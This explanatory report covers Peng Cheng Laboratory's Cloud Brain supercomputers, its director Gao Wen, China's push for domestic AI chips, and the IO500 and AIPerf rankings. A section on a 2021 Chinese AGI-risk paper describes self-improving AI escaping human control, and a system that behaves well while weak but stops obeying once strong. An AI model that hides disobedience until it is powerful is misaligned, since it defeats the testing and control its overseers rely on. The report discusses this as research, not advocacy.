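# Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain supercomputers and China's domestic AI compute

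## What is Peng Cheng Laboratory, and who leads it and the Cloud Brain project?

Peng Cheng Laboratory is a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, the technology hub beside Hong Kong. It researches communication networks, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, and it builds and runs Cloud Brain (鹏城云脑), a line of three computing clusters for training AI models. Cloud Brain I used chips from the American company Nvidia, while Cloud Brain II and III use Chinese chips. Cloud Brain III began trial operation in October 2026.

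An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a huge list of numbers. To train it, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI accelerators are chips that specialise in it. A big model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread it and its data over a training cluster, which is a group of hundreds or thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. The cluster's speed depends on its network and storage as well as its chips.

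The usual unit of speed is the petaFLOPS, a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second (Chinese sources write "P"). The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Physics simulations often need 64 bits. AI models work with less precise arithmetic, so their builders use 16 bits or fewer, which chips process much faster. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a slide deck from about 2021, the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, says Huawei's Ascend 910 chip performs 256 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 512 trillion in integer arithmetic. Reaching a thousand trillion operations a second therefore takes four of these chips at 16 bits, but only two in integer arithmetic.

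Cloud Brain II uses the Ascend 910, a 2019 chip from Huawei's Ascend family of AI accelerators. Gao rated it at twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 2017 V100. Software written for Nvidia hardware has to be reworked to run on Ascend, so Huawei also makes MindSpore, a framework for building and training models on its own chips.

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US government can therefore cut off supply to a Chinese laboratory that relies on American accelerators, which is why the Chinese state wants domestic chips.

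### A local foundation with a national task

The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a short profile by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. *PCL*, an entry in the online directory labindex, gives the month as March. The laboratory is formally a "new type of research and development institution", a label Chinese officials use for institutes with more freedom in hiring and raising outside money than the older state academies.

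Although its founders were local, MERICS treats the laboratory as part of China's national laboratory system. In a doctoral recruitment notice from about 2022, the laboratory (鹏城实验室 in Chinese) described itself as an institution approved by the central leadership and an important part of the country's "strategic scientific and technological force". It claimed 31 academicians, meaning members of China's national academies. MERICS counts around 410 scientists there in fields that the state classes as frontier and strategic. The laboratory trains doctoral students jointly with universities. It had seven partner universities in 2022, including Peking University and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and planned to add more the following year.

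labindex estimates the laboratory's budget at 10 to 12 billion yuan a year ($1.4 to $1.7 billion), but it gives no source, so the figure deserves little weight. Gao's slides are better evidence of whom the laboratory answers to. He lists Cloud Brain II as major science infrastructure of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's planning body, under the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025. On the same slide, he describes the machine as serving Shenzhen's demand for AI. So the laboratory has at least two patrons. Shenzhen wants an AI industry, and the central government wants independence from foreign suppliers. It is unclear how they divide the cost.

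The laboratory also hosts one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network on which people practise attack and defence. Fang Binxing, the founding father of China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, is behind the range. MERICS reports that the People's Liberation Army is believed to rehearse offensive operations on it, but does not say who believes this. Concern about military uses led the US Commerce Department to put the laboratory on its Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence.

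### The people in charge

Gao Wen has run the laboratory from the start. Informa Tech's *2026 全球云网宽带产业协会(WBBA) 上海论坛* (2026), a speaker's biography for a June 2026 conference in Shanghai, gives his title as founding director. He still held the post on 13 September 2026, when 孙 and 郑 (2026) reported one of his speeches for the China News Service in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*.

He is a computer scientist, a chair professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Before Cloud Brain he was best known for his work on video coding, the compression methods that make digital video small enough to store and send. From 2002 he led the group that wrote AVS, a Chinese video coding standard meant to save the country's manufacturers from paying licence fees on foreign standards. AVS was an early attempt to replace foreign-controlled technology with a Chinese alternative, as Cloud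 Brain II later tried to do with chips.

He has also been vice president of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, and chairman of the China Computer Federation. He served three terms on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the state, and now sits in the national legislature. According to the Informa Tech biography, he has won seven state science awards as the leading contributor, and an award from the IEEE, the international engineers' association, in 2025.

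Tian Yonghong, also a Peking University computer scientist, has overseen the machines more directly. In April 2022 he was director of the laboratory's Cloud Brain Research Center and deputy director of its network intelligence department, according to MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022). At a meeting that month, the laboratory and Huawei's MindSpore team agreed to form a joint research group. Tian said the group would study and optimise Ascend-based clusters, with Cloud Brain II as the test case.

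Broadly, Huawei supplies the accelerators, servers and basic software. The laboratory assembles them at a scale that few customers would have tried in 2020, finds out what breaks, and helps supply what is missing. Gao describes a series of events at which developers came to Shenzhen to adapt existing models to run under MindSpore. Three rounds produced more than 70 models, over 60% of all the converted models in MindSpore's public library at the time. This helped Huawei because a new chip attracts few users until it has software, and few developers write software for a chip that lacks users.

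Peking University and Tsinghua University are both listed as partners in the project that won a state prize in 2026, but press reports of the prize do not describe what each contributed. Peking University's connection comes partly through Gao and Tian, who both hold posts there.

### Gao Wen's place in AI policy

On 31 October 2018, Gao gave the lecture at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), a Stanford project's English version of the official report, confirms the date and speaker. At these sessions, a leading expert briefs the leadership on a subject. The sessions also signal priorities to lower officials and help build agreement at the top. Gao already sat on the expert committee that the government had formed that year to advise on its national AI plan.

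Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, told the session that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He said this four years before the chip controls of 2022, so the wish for independence predates the rules that made it urgent. The official report gives Xi's remarks at length but covers Gao's lecture in a single sentence, which mentions only that he explained the issue and offered suggestions. The lecture is good evidence that Gao had access to the party's leaders, but not that he influenced what Xi said.

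This kind of access counts for more in China than it might elsewhere. Sheehan (2024), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that senior academics there have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, because they fill the government's advisory bodies while business leaders mostly keep out of public debate. Sheehan described Gao in 2024 as the only scientist to have led the Politburo in a session on AI, but Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at a second one in April 2025, according to the official account translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

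Gao's policy aims are fairly clear from his talks. In the slides from about 2021, he argues that the AI community needs a provider like his laboratory to supply data, enough computing power to train large models, and open-source models that others can build on. He contrasts GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that outsiders could use only as a paid service, with the laboratory's PanGu, whose code, data and model he describes as open. He also wanted outsiders to use the machine itself, and Cloud Brain II was to lend more than 80 petaFLOPS to a national open-source software contest with over 5,000 entrants.

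Hospitals, police forces and city governments cannot simply publish their records, so Gao's approach sends the program to the data. A researcher writes and debugs a program on sample or substitute data, then sends it to a secure platform that holds the real records. The program runs there, reviewers check the output, and only results such as a trained model's parameters leave the platform. The weak point, according to Gao, is that someone could smuggle private data out inside the results, so the scheme depends on the reviewers to catch it.

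He was arguing for his own institute, but he has continued to make the same case. 孙 and 郑 report that in the speech of September 2026 he called for a national base for AI-driven research that would coordinate computing clusters, scientific data and automated laboratories. He also wanted faster and longer-term grants, prizes for solving set problems, less paperwork for scientists, and quicker transfer of research from the laboratory to the factory.

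### The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence

Gao is also the last of seven authors on "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" (*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*; 刘, 张 and colleagues, 2021). The paper is one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle every kind of intelligent task instead of just one. It appeared in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, with funding from an academy project on AI safety and self-reliance.

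The authors trace the danger to three sources. The first is that nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its answers, so a doctor who uses a diagnostic system can trust it only statistically. The second is ordinary unreliability, for which they cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to hold. The third, which worries them most, is losing control of a system that improves itself. They argue that once a machine can design better machines, progress speeds up and outpaces human understanding. Testing may not help much, because a system could behave well while it is weak and stop obeying once it is strong. They warn that if such an "intelligence explosion" comes, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people have prepared for it.

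They propose both practical and speculative countermeasures. They want researchers to work on explaining models, set explicit rules for what a system may do, monitor its actions, interrupt it when those actions depart from the intended values, and agree on technical standards. Later, they want developers to choose a system's motives before it becomes powerful and find ways to give it human values. They also call for international cooperation and admit that Chinese researchers had paid less attention to the safety of AGI than to building AI.

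Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper "rather meandering" and in places confused. For instance, the paper presents evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, but a paragraph later describes imitating the evolution of those values as extremely difficult. The paper also recommends building AGI on methods that let a machine learn how to learn, then concludes that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. The essay does not mention this tension, but it is hard to see how a developer could do both.

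Although the paper's claims were familiar in the West, Sheehan thinks it is notable because Gao, who signed it, had lectured the Politburo. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, reported that Gao again called there for interpretable models, control over their values, technical standards and international collaboration. Sheehan notes that at the same conference Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while other senior Chinese scientists pressed for an urgent shift of effort towards safety. Gao's view, at least in 2024, that the danger was a long way off probably explains how he can warn of catastrophe while building ever larger training clusters.

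### The state award of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first prize in the State Science and Technology Progress Award, one of the highest honours in Chinese science. The laboratory was the lead institution for the winning entry, the "'Peng Cheng Cloud Brain' ultra-large-scale domestic intelligent computing system and industrialisation project". *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (熊, 2026) lists Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University among the partners. The longer list in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！* (钟, 2026) adds the speech-technology company iFlytek and the three state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom).

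The prize was for Cloud Brain II and the work that grew out of it, not for Cloud Brain III, which had yet to start trial operation. 熊 describes the achievement as the first very large AI computing system built entirely from Chinese technology, along with the basic software layers it needs. 丰, 黎 and colleagues (2026), in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓*, describe the engineering in more detail, listing work on linking the chips, scheduling work across the cluster, and writing the software in-house. The word "industrialisation" in the winning project's title refers to a second claim, that the design spread to computing centres and companies across China.

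熊 writes that the project solved the problem of China's dependence on others for high-end AI computing, but 丰 and colleagues write only that it eased the problem. All three reports come from Guangdong newspapers, which were celebrating the first year the province had led two first-prize projects. None of the reports quotes the judges' reasons, and their descriptions of the work most likely come from the winners. The award shows how highly the Chinese state rates Cloud Brain II, but it is not an independent test of the machine.

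## How were the three Cloud Brain machines built, and how large are they?

Cloud Brain II, the machine behind the prize, is the second of three. It was about ten times as fast as Cloud Brain I, and Cloud Brain III will be about fifteen times as fast as Cloud Brain II once it is complete. These comparisons use peak speeds, meaning the rate at which the chips could do arithmetic if they never had to wait.

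| | Cloud Brain I | Cloud Brain II | Cloud Brain III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia | 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910s | Huawei Ascend 910Cs, under the 2023 plan |
| Peak speed | 100 to 120 petaFLOPS | About 1,000 petaFLOPS | 10,000 petaFLOPS in trial operation, 16,000 planned |
| Storage | – | 64 petabytes | Exabyte scale |
| Expected start | – | 2020 | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
| Actual start | 2018 or 2019 | October 2020 | October 2026, in part |

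### Cloud Brain I

The first machine ran on American chips. In a talk in November 2023, Gao said that the laboratory had developed it in 2019 with Nvidia chips and a speed of 120 petaFLOPS, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*, which summarises a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Chinese accounts, however, tend to present Cloud Brain as a domestic project from the outset. For example, 南方日报's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026), a report in Guangdong's main party newspaper, traces Cloud Brain's growth from 100 petaFLOPS in 2018 to 16,000 in 2026 without mentioning Nvidia.

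The two dates probably refer to different things. The newspaper uses 2018, the year the laboratory opened, for the start of the whole Cloud Brain project, while Gao was dating the machine. His date is better for the hardware, although he was speaking four years after the event. The difference between 100 and 120 petaFLOPS may be rounding, or the laboratory may have added chips.

Neither account identifies the Nvidia model. If it was the V100, Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip until 2020, Cloud Brain I had around 940 of them, based on Gao's rating of the V100 at half the speed of an Ascend 910. The laboratory could still buy such chips because the US controls on advanced AI chips only came three years later.

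### Cloud Brain II

The laboratory and Huawei launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II in November 2019. They built it on the Atlas 900, a ready-made Huawei cluster that combines Ascend accelerators with the company's general-purpose Kunpeng processors. SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* gives the speed at launch as 100 petaFLOPS, with 1,000 planned for the following year. The launch figure is the same as the one for Cloud Brain I, so the two are easy to confuse. About 390 Ascend 910s are enough to reach 100 petaFLOPS, so the first phase was less than a tenth of the eventual machine.

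In September 2020, Shenzhen Government Online reported that Ren Jingfei, deputy chief of the laboratory's AI research centre, expected tests of Cloud Brain II to begin that October. The laboratory planned to install four Atlas 900 clusters to reach 1,000 petaFLOPS. Trial operation began in October, as expected. Gao later dated the finished machine to 2020 and put its performance at more than 1,000 petaFLOPS, in line with the plan.

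The hardware figures in Gao's slides make it possible to check the headline speed. He lists 4,096 Ascend 910s, and at 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second each they come to 1,049 petaFLOPS. The advertised 1,000 is therefore a 16-bit peak. (The slide's English wording, "self-designed chips", is a mistranslation. The Chinese means "specially designed", and the designer was Huawei.)

Keeping all 4,096 accelerators busy on one model is harder than buying them. Gao describes changes for this purpose both inside each server and in the network between servers.

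Accelerators do the arithmetic, but ordinary processors have to read the training data, decode images or split text into pieces, and assign the work. If these processors fall behind, the accelerators sit idle. The laboratory therefore changed the design of each node, or server, from two x86 processors, which usually come from the American companies Intel and AMD, to four Kunpengs. The 2,048 Kunpengs are divided among 512 nodes, each with eight accelerators. Gao says the new ratio improved performance significantly, but he gives no measurement.

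In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator uses its own batch of examples at each training step to calculate how the model's numbers should change. All the accelerators must then combine their results before any can start the next step, so one slow link can hold up 4,096 chips. In the original design, the links between the four Atlas 900 clusters could carry only half the traffic that the machines below them could send, which engineers call a convergence ratio of 0.5. The laboratory raised the ratio to 1.0 so that all 512 nodes could send at full speed at once and work on a single job.

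It also replaced the pairs of 25-gigabit connections that carry data through the machine with pairs of 100-gigabit ones. The upgrade required 48 extra switches and 4,096 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for a fibre cable. Gao gives the network's latency, the delay before a message arrives, as two microseconds, long enough for an Ascend 910 to do about 500 million operations.

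The accelerators share a storage system of 64 petabytes, or 64 million gigabytes. It holds the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that engineers save regularly so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. The raw text that the laboratory collected for its PanGu language model came to 80 terabytes, about one eight-hundredth of the system's capacity.

Even with a fast network, someone has to decide which chip does what. The largest version of PanGu had 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each they fill 400 gigabytes, and the extra values that training needs typically bring the total to around 3,000 gigabytes. No accelerator of the time had anything like that much memory. Gao's slides show how the laboratory combined four ways of dividing the work:

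- In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different examples and then average their adjustments.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group, like stations on an assembly line.
- In operator-level parallelism, several chips share a single large multiplication, each taking part of the grid of numbers.
- In optimizer parallelism, the copies of the model divide up the bookkeeping values that guide each adjustment, so that each chip does not have to store the full set.

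Chips that share a multiplication must exchange results many times in every step, so engineers usually keep them close together, on the fastest links. A pipeline needs less communication, but the later groups of chips sit idle until the first results reach them. Data parallelism is the easiest to extend, but it does not by itself help fit a large model into memory. A run on thousands of chips therefore needs a mixture of these methods, and a poor choice can waste much of the machine's capacity.

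Few jobs need all of Cloud Brain II. The 80 petaFLOPS that Gao set aside for a software contest, for instance, is the capacity of about 310 of its 4,096 chips. 南方日报 reports that the laboratory opens 70% of the machine's hours to outside users, and that it has supported the training of nearly a thousand Chinese models.

### Cloud Brain III

Gao announced the third machine on 3 November 2023 at an AI forum at Peking University. According to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023), it would use the Ascend 910C, then a new version of Huawei's chip, and reach up to 16,000 petaFLOPS. Gao expected it to "probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform. The laboratory hoped to open it around late 2024 to early 2025, according to China Economic Review.

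Cloud Brain was the only Shenzhen project on the list of major science facilities in the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025. Gao's slides identified the listed project as Cloud Brain II, while the financial news agency 财联社 (2026), in *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首*, identifies it as Cloud Brain III. Since Cloud Brain II was already running when the plan began, the listing most likely covered the expansion. Cloud Brain III had still not opened when the plan ended.

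Cloud Brain III differs from its predecessor in size and in its design, which uses supernodes. In July 2026 the laboratory and an industry body, the Global Computing Consortium, published a white paper with 38 participating organisations that set out to define the term. According to *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026), a guide to Huawei's supernodes, the white paper defines a supernode as many servers with very fast links between them and a single system of memory addresses, so that software can treat the group as one computer.

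A supernode differs from a cluster with a better network in that its chips share memory addresses, so one chip can read another's memory more or less as it reads its own. In an ordinary cluster, software on both sides has to pack, send and unpack a message to move data between servers. Shared addresses help most with mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialised parts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The parts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange small pieces of data.

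A supernode at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gives an idea of the scale. HKUST(GZ)'s *Trial Operation of the HPC Domestic Cluster (Phase IV)* describes 48 servers with eight Ascend 910Cs each, or 384 chips. Each chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 49,000 gigabytes, many times what a model the size of PanGu needs in training. The links between chips run at 784 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,200 for a chip's own memory. Reading from a neighbouring chip is therefore about four times slower than reading locally, and software has to account for this even if the supernode looks like one computer. Cloud Brain III may use a different layout, since the laboratory describes its supernode architecture as the first of its kind and has published few details.

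The storage came before most of the computing power. By June 2026 it was complete enough for the laboratory to enter it in the IO500, a ranking of storage systems. The news agency 财联社 put its total bandwidth at more than 100 terabytes a second and its capacity at the exabyte scale. One exabyte is about sixteen times what Cloud Brain II can store, so storage has grown roughly in step with computing speed. The agency also reported that a single cluster can manage 512 nodes. These are probably storage nodes, or the nodes in one of several clusters, because 512 servers with eight Ascend 910Cs each would supply only about a fifth of the planned 16,000 petaFLOPS.

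### The trial operation of October 2026

The laboratory put part of Cloud Brain III, with 10,000 petaFLOPS of computing power, into trial operation at the World Computing Network Conference, held in Shenzhen on 15 and 16 October 2026, and will keep building the machine while operating it, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). The machine is meant to train Chinese models, support AI for scientific research, and serve as a core node of the China Computing Network, a project to link computing centres across the country.

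睿思网 is a trade account that covers infrastructure and property, so it is a weaker source than a major newspaper or the laboratory. Its notice is consistent with a July report in 南方日报 that the machine would reach 16,000 petaFLOPS on its completion in 2026. After October the laboratory still had 6,000 petaFLOPS to add, more than a third of the planned total.

The opening came about a year and a half to two years later than the laboratory had hoped in 2023. 睿思网 gives no reason for the delay. The chip was evidently available in some quantity by the original date, because Huawei (2025) described its engineers working from January to April 2025 to make the 910B and 910C meet the needs of customers who wanted to run DeepSeek's models, in the opening speech at its annual conference. It is unclear whether Huawei could spare more than ten thousand 910Cs for one laboratory. A chip shortage is the most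 obvious explanation, but problems with the new supernode design, the software or the building could also have caused the delay.

Which chip the laboratory installed is also uncertain. The 910C is still the most likely, since Gao named it and other new clusters were still adopting it in early 2026. But 睿思网 describes the hardware only as domestic, and by September 2026 Huawei had announced a supernode based on a later chip, the Ascend 960. A machine that opens in stages could contain more than one generation of chip.

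Shenzhen has another large Ascend 910C cluster, which belongs to a separate municipal project. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) gives its speed as 11,000 petaFLOPS, which covers only the second phase. An earlier phase of 3,000 brings the total to 14,000, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. The second phase began operating on 26 March 2026, almost seven months before Cloud Brain III opened. The two are easy to confuse because both are in Shenzhen, use Chinese chips and have similar headline figures. By those figures, the municipal project was the larger of the two in October 2026, and Cloud Brain III will overtake it only when complete.

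### How much computing is 16,000 petaFLOPS?

A supernode of 384 Ascend 910C chips peaks at about 300 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, or 0.78 per chip. At that rate, the full machine's 16,000 petaFLOPS would require about 20,500 chips, or 53 supernodes, and the 10,000 petaFLOPS now in trial operation would require about 12,800 chips, or 33 supernodes. The full machine would have five times as many accelerators as Cloud Brain II, each about three times as fast.

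At peak, the complete Cloud Brain III equals about 16,000 Nvidia H100s, and the part in trial operation about 10,000. The H100 is a 2022 chip that many Western companies used to train their models. These counts use its speed of roughly 1 petaFLOPS in dense 16-bit arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a figure about twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip certain zeros, and using that figure would halve both counts.

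These estimates assume that the machine uses the 910C and that its 16,000 petaFLOPS is a 16-bit figure. The second assumption is reasonable because the laboratory used a 16-bit figure for Cloud Brain II. If the 16,000 petaFLOPS is instead an 8-bit figure, the chip count and the H100 equivalent both fall by about half, because such chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

Either way, the machine is unlikely to be the world's largest, as Gao had predicted. 陈 describes clusters of 100,000 accelerators as the new standard for training the most advanced models, about five times the estimated number in Cloud Brain III.

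No cluster reaches its peak speed in practice. Chips wait for data from storage and for results from other chips, and when one fails, the whole job may have to restart from the last checkpoint. Engineers measure efficiency as the share of peak arithmetic that goes into training the model. Huawei's simulations, which 陈 cites, suggest that in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, communication can take up more than 40% of training time and this share is often below 30%. Huawei sells supernodes as the remedy, so it has an incentive to make ordinary clusters look inefficient. Cloud Brain III is much smaller than the simulated clusters, so it should lose less time to communication.

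Still, 30% is a cautious working figure. At that rate, the full machine would deliver 4,800 petaFLOPS of useful work. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 24 days, compared with one week at peak speed. The European Union presumes that models trained with more computation than this pose a systemic risk. On the 10,000 petaFLOPS in trial operation, the same run would take about 39 days. H100 clusters also fall well short of their peak, so the comparison with 16,000 H100s holds only if both machines lose a similar share. Software for Nvidia chips is older and more widely used, which probably gives the H100s an advantage not reflected in the peak figures.

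## What do the rankings and the models trained on the machines show?

Most of Cloud Brain's international reputation comes from the IO500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputer storage in which Cloud Brain II and III have both come first. The test measures how fast a machine reads and writes data and how fast it keeps track of its files. It does not use the AI accelerators, so the ranking does not measure computing speed.

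### How the IO500 works

A group of servers, called client nodes, runs thousands of copies of a test program, all using the same storage at once. The first tests measure bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second. *A Treasure Trove of Performance* (Kunkel, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy version and a hard one. In the easy version, each copy writes one long file of its own, while in the hard version all the copies write interleaved pieces of 47,008 bytes into a single shared file. The program then reads everything back, which gives four bandwidth figures, one for writing and one for reading in each version.

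Other tests measure how fast the system handles metadata, its records of each file's name, size and location. The program creates huge numbers of tiny files, looks up their details and deletes them. In the easy version, each copy of the program has its own directory and the files are empty, while in the hard version all the copies share one directory and each file holds a little data. Another test searches through all the files. For the June 2026 edition, IO500 (2026), the group that runs the ranking, added random four-kilobyte reads to reflect how AI workloads use storage.

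Each writing test lasts at least 300 seconds, and then every copy has to finish its remaining work. A few slow copies can therefore lower the result, much as one slow chip delays a training run.

The bandwidth score is the geometric mean of the four bandwidth figures, meaning the fourth root of their product. The metadata score is likewise a geometric mean of metadata rates. The final score combines the two:

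overall score = √(bandwidth score × metadata score)

A system that handles metadata a hundred times faster gets ten times the IO500 score, even if it moves data no faster. In *Repository-Scale Performance Characterization of the IO500 Benchmark*, Sharma, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2026) examined 294 results from 2019 to 2025 and found that metadata rates vary much more between systems than bandwidth does. They compare a British system that scored 152 with a Japanese one that scored 146. The Japanese system had 14 times the bandwidth, while the British one handled metadata 15 times faster, so a laboratory choosing between them would learn almost nothing from the overall scores.

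### Full, research, production and ten-node lists

The IO500 publishes several lists from the same pool of results. The Full List includes every result. The Production List covers systems in regular use, and IO500's *Production ISC26 List* (2026) shows only the best result for each system. The Research List also includes experimental set-ups, which engineers can tune for the test. The Production and Research lists each have a ten-node version, in which exactly ten client nodes run the test, although the storage behind them can be any size.

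Cloud Brain III came first on the Full and Research lists in June 2026 but was not on the Production List. It began trial operation four months later.

Another Chinese company, the supercomputer maker Sugon, took first place on both production lists in the same edition (赵 and 朱, 2026, *最新IO500榜单公布*). It lost both places in September, when the IO500 committee moved its entry to the Research List because too few details of its design were public and the file system was not widely available. The decision restored Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, to first place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned Chinese supercomputer maker stripped of IO500 benchmark crown*. The committee objected that outsiders could not reproduce Sugon's result, but it did not dispute the system's speed.

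### Cloud Brain's scores

Cloud Brain II first led the ranking in November 2020, scoring 7,043.99 overall and 1,129.75 on the ten-node test. It was the first Chinese system to do so, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and the laboratory ran the test with Tsinghua University and Huawei. In 2021 it led both lists again, with nearly 20 times the runner-up's score on the main list, according to a Huawei statement quoted in Global Times' *Supercomputer armed with Huawei AI system wins two global championships* (2021). Its score on the main list was almost certainly 36,850, the highest that Kunkel and colleagues found in their sample from 2021 and 2022.

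In May 2023 the machine achieved a storage score of more than 210,000 using SuperFS, a file system written by a Tsinghua research group, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua's Storage Research Group takes honors on World Top 500 List* (2023). The score had risen about thirtyfold in two and a half years, while the total computing speed of the machine's Ascend chips had stayed at about 1,000 petaFLOPS. Much of the gain probably came from better software.

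Cloud Brain III scored 603,334.58 in June 2026, on Huawei's OceanStor A800 storage. Huawei (2026) calls this 2.8 times the previous record, which fits the top score of 210,255 that Sharma and colleagues found for the years up to 2025. The test used 664 client nodes and 79,680 copies of the program. The overall score is nearly 19 times Aurora's, but the two parts of the score tell different stories:

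| | Cloud Brain III | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 603,334.58 | 32,165.90 |
| Bandwidth (GiB per second) | 8,291 | 10,066 |
| Metadata (thousand operations per second) | 43,903,984 | 102,785 |
| Client nodes | 664 | 300 |

In a 2023 test, Aurora moved data about 20% faster than Cloud Brain III with fewer than half as many client nodes. Cloud Brain III scored higher overall only because it handled metadata 427 times faster. With Aurora's metadata rate, it would have scored about 29,000, behind Aurora.

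At 44 billion operations a second, each copy of the test program completed one about every 1.8 microseconds. A message takes about that long to cross a fast network, so the system probably answered many requests from memory close to the client nodes, or handled them in batches. Huawei credits the result partly to a multi-level cache, which keeps frequently used information in fast memory. These techniques are legitimate and help when a training set consists of millions of small images. They matter less for a language model, because engineers usually pack its training text into large files.

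科技日报's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026) also repeats the claim that the storage system can move more than 100 terabytes a second, but its IO500 bandwidth figure is about 9 terabytes a second. The two are not strictly comparable, because the IO500 averages easy and hard patterns of use and the client nodes may have limited the speed. Still, the 100-terabyte figure is best read as what the hardware could do in ideal conditions.

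Even 9 terabytes a second is more than most training needs. Slow storage can severely delay a training run, but once storage is fast enough, more speed helps very little. A checkpoint of a model the size of PanGu, at around 3,000 gigabytes, would take a third of a second to write at that speed and three to four seconds at a tenth of it. The difference hardly matters if engineers save a checkpoint every hour.

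### Twelve first places in a row?

Chinese press reports credit Cloud Brain with twelve consecutive first places on the IO500. The list comes out twice a year, in November and in June or late May, so this would mean that a Cloud Brain machine led all twelve editions from November 2020 to June 2026.

For the main ranking, this is probably true. The scores above account for November 2020, 2021, May 2023 and June 2026. Between those dates, a result keeps its place until a higher score beats it, which is why Aurora's 2023 result could still lead the Production List in 2026. Cloud Brain II's score from May 2023 was still the highest in the archive at the end of 2025, so it would have led six editions with one test. The twelve first places therefore come from a handful of record-setting tests. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) fits this account, since the best newcomer to the Research List in November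 2025 entered in sixth place. The evidence is weakest for 2022, because Kunkel and colleagues had only some of that year's submissions.

The claim is false for the ten-node ranking. Sugon (2026) says it won that ranking in November 2022. In May 2023, Cheeloo-1, a cluster at the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, led the research version with a score of more than 130,000, according to China Daily's *NSCCJN boasts high computing performance* (2023). With ten client nodes, Cheeloo-1 scored four times as high as Aurora did with 300. Aurora is one of the five fastest supercomputers at 64-bit arithmetic, so a high IO500 score does not require a large or fast computer.

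### Tests of computing speed

Cloud Brain II has also run benchmarks that use its accelerators. One is AIPerf, which researchers from the laboratory, Tsinghua and other institutions published in 2020. It measures how many arithmetic operations a machine completes per second while automatically searching for a good image-recognition model by training many candidates. Cloud Brain II reached 194.5 petaFLOPS using all 4,096 of its chips, and it ranked first in the inaugural AIPerf500 list in November 2020.

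That is less than a fifth of Cloud Brain II's peak of 1,049 petaFLOPS. The figure was measured on the full machine and shows how far real work can fall below the advertised speed. It is not a good estimate for PanGu, because image models of that kind tend to use accelerators less efficiently than large language models do. The ranking deserves less weight than the measurement, because the laboratory helped design the test. AIPerf also barely tests the network that links the servers, since different servers can train different candidates without exchanging much data.

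MLPerf, an industry benchmark, is a more demanding comparison because it measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy. An entrant cannot win just by performing many calculations. The laboratory and Peking University submitted results to the June 2021 round, where other entrants included Nvidia, Google, Intel and the British chipmaker Graphcore.

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, uses Linpack, which solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. No Cloud Brain machine was in the top ten in June 2026, according to TOP500 (2026), or in November, when the top ten had not changed. This is no surprise, because Ascend chips specialise in 16-bit and lower precision. A Linpack result would make a Cloud Brain machine look much weaker than it is at training AI models.

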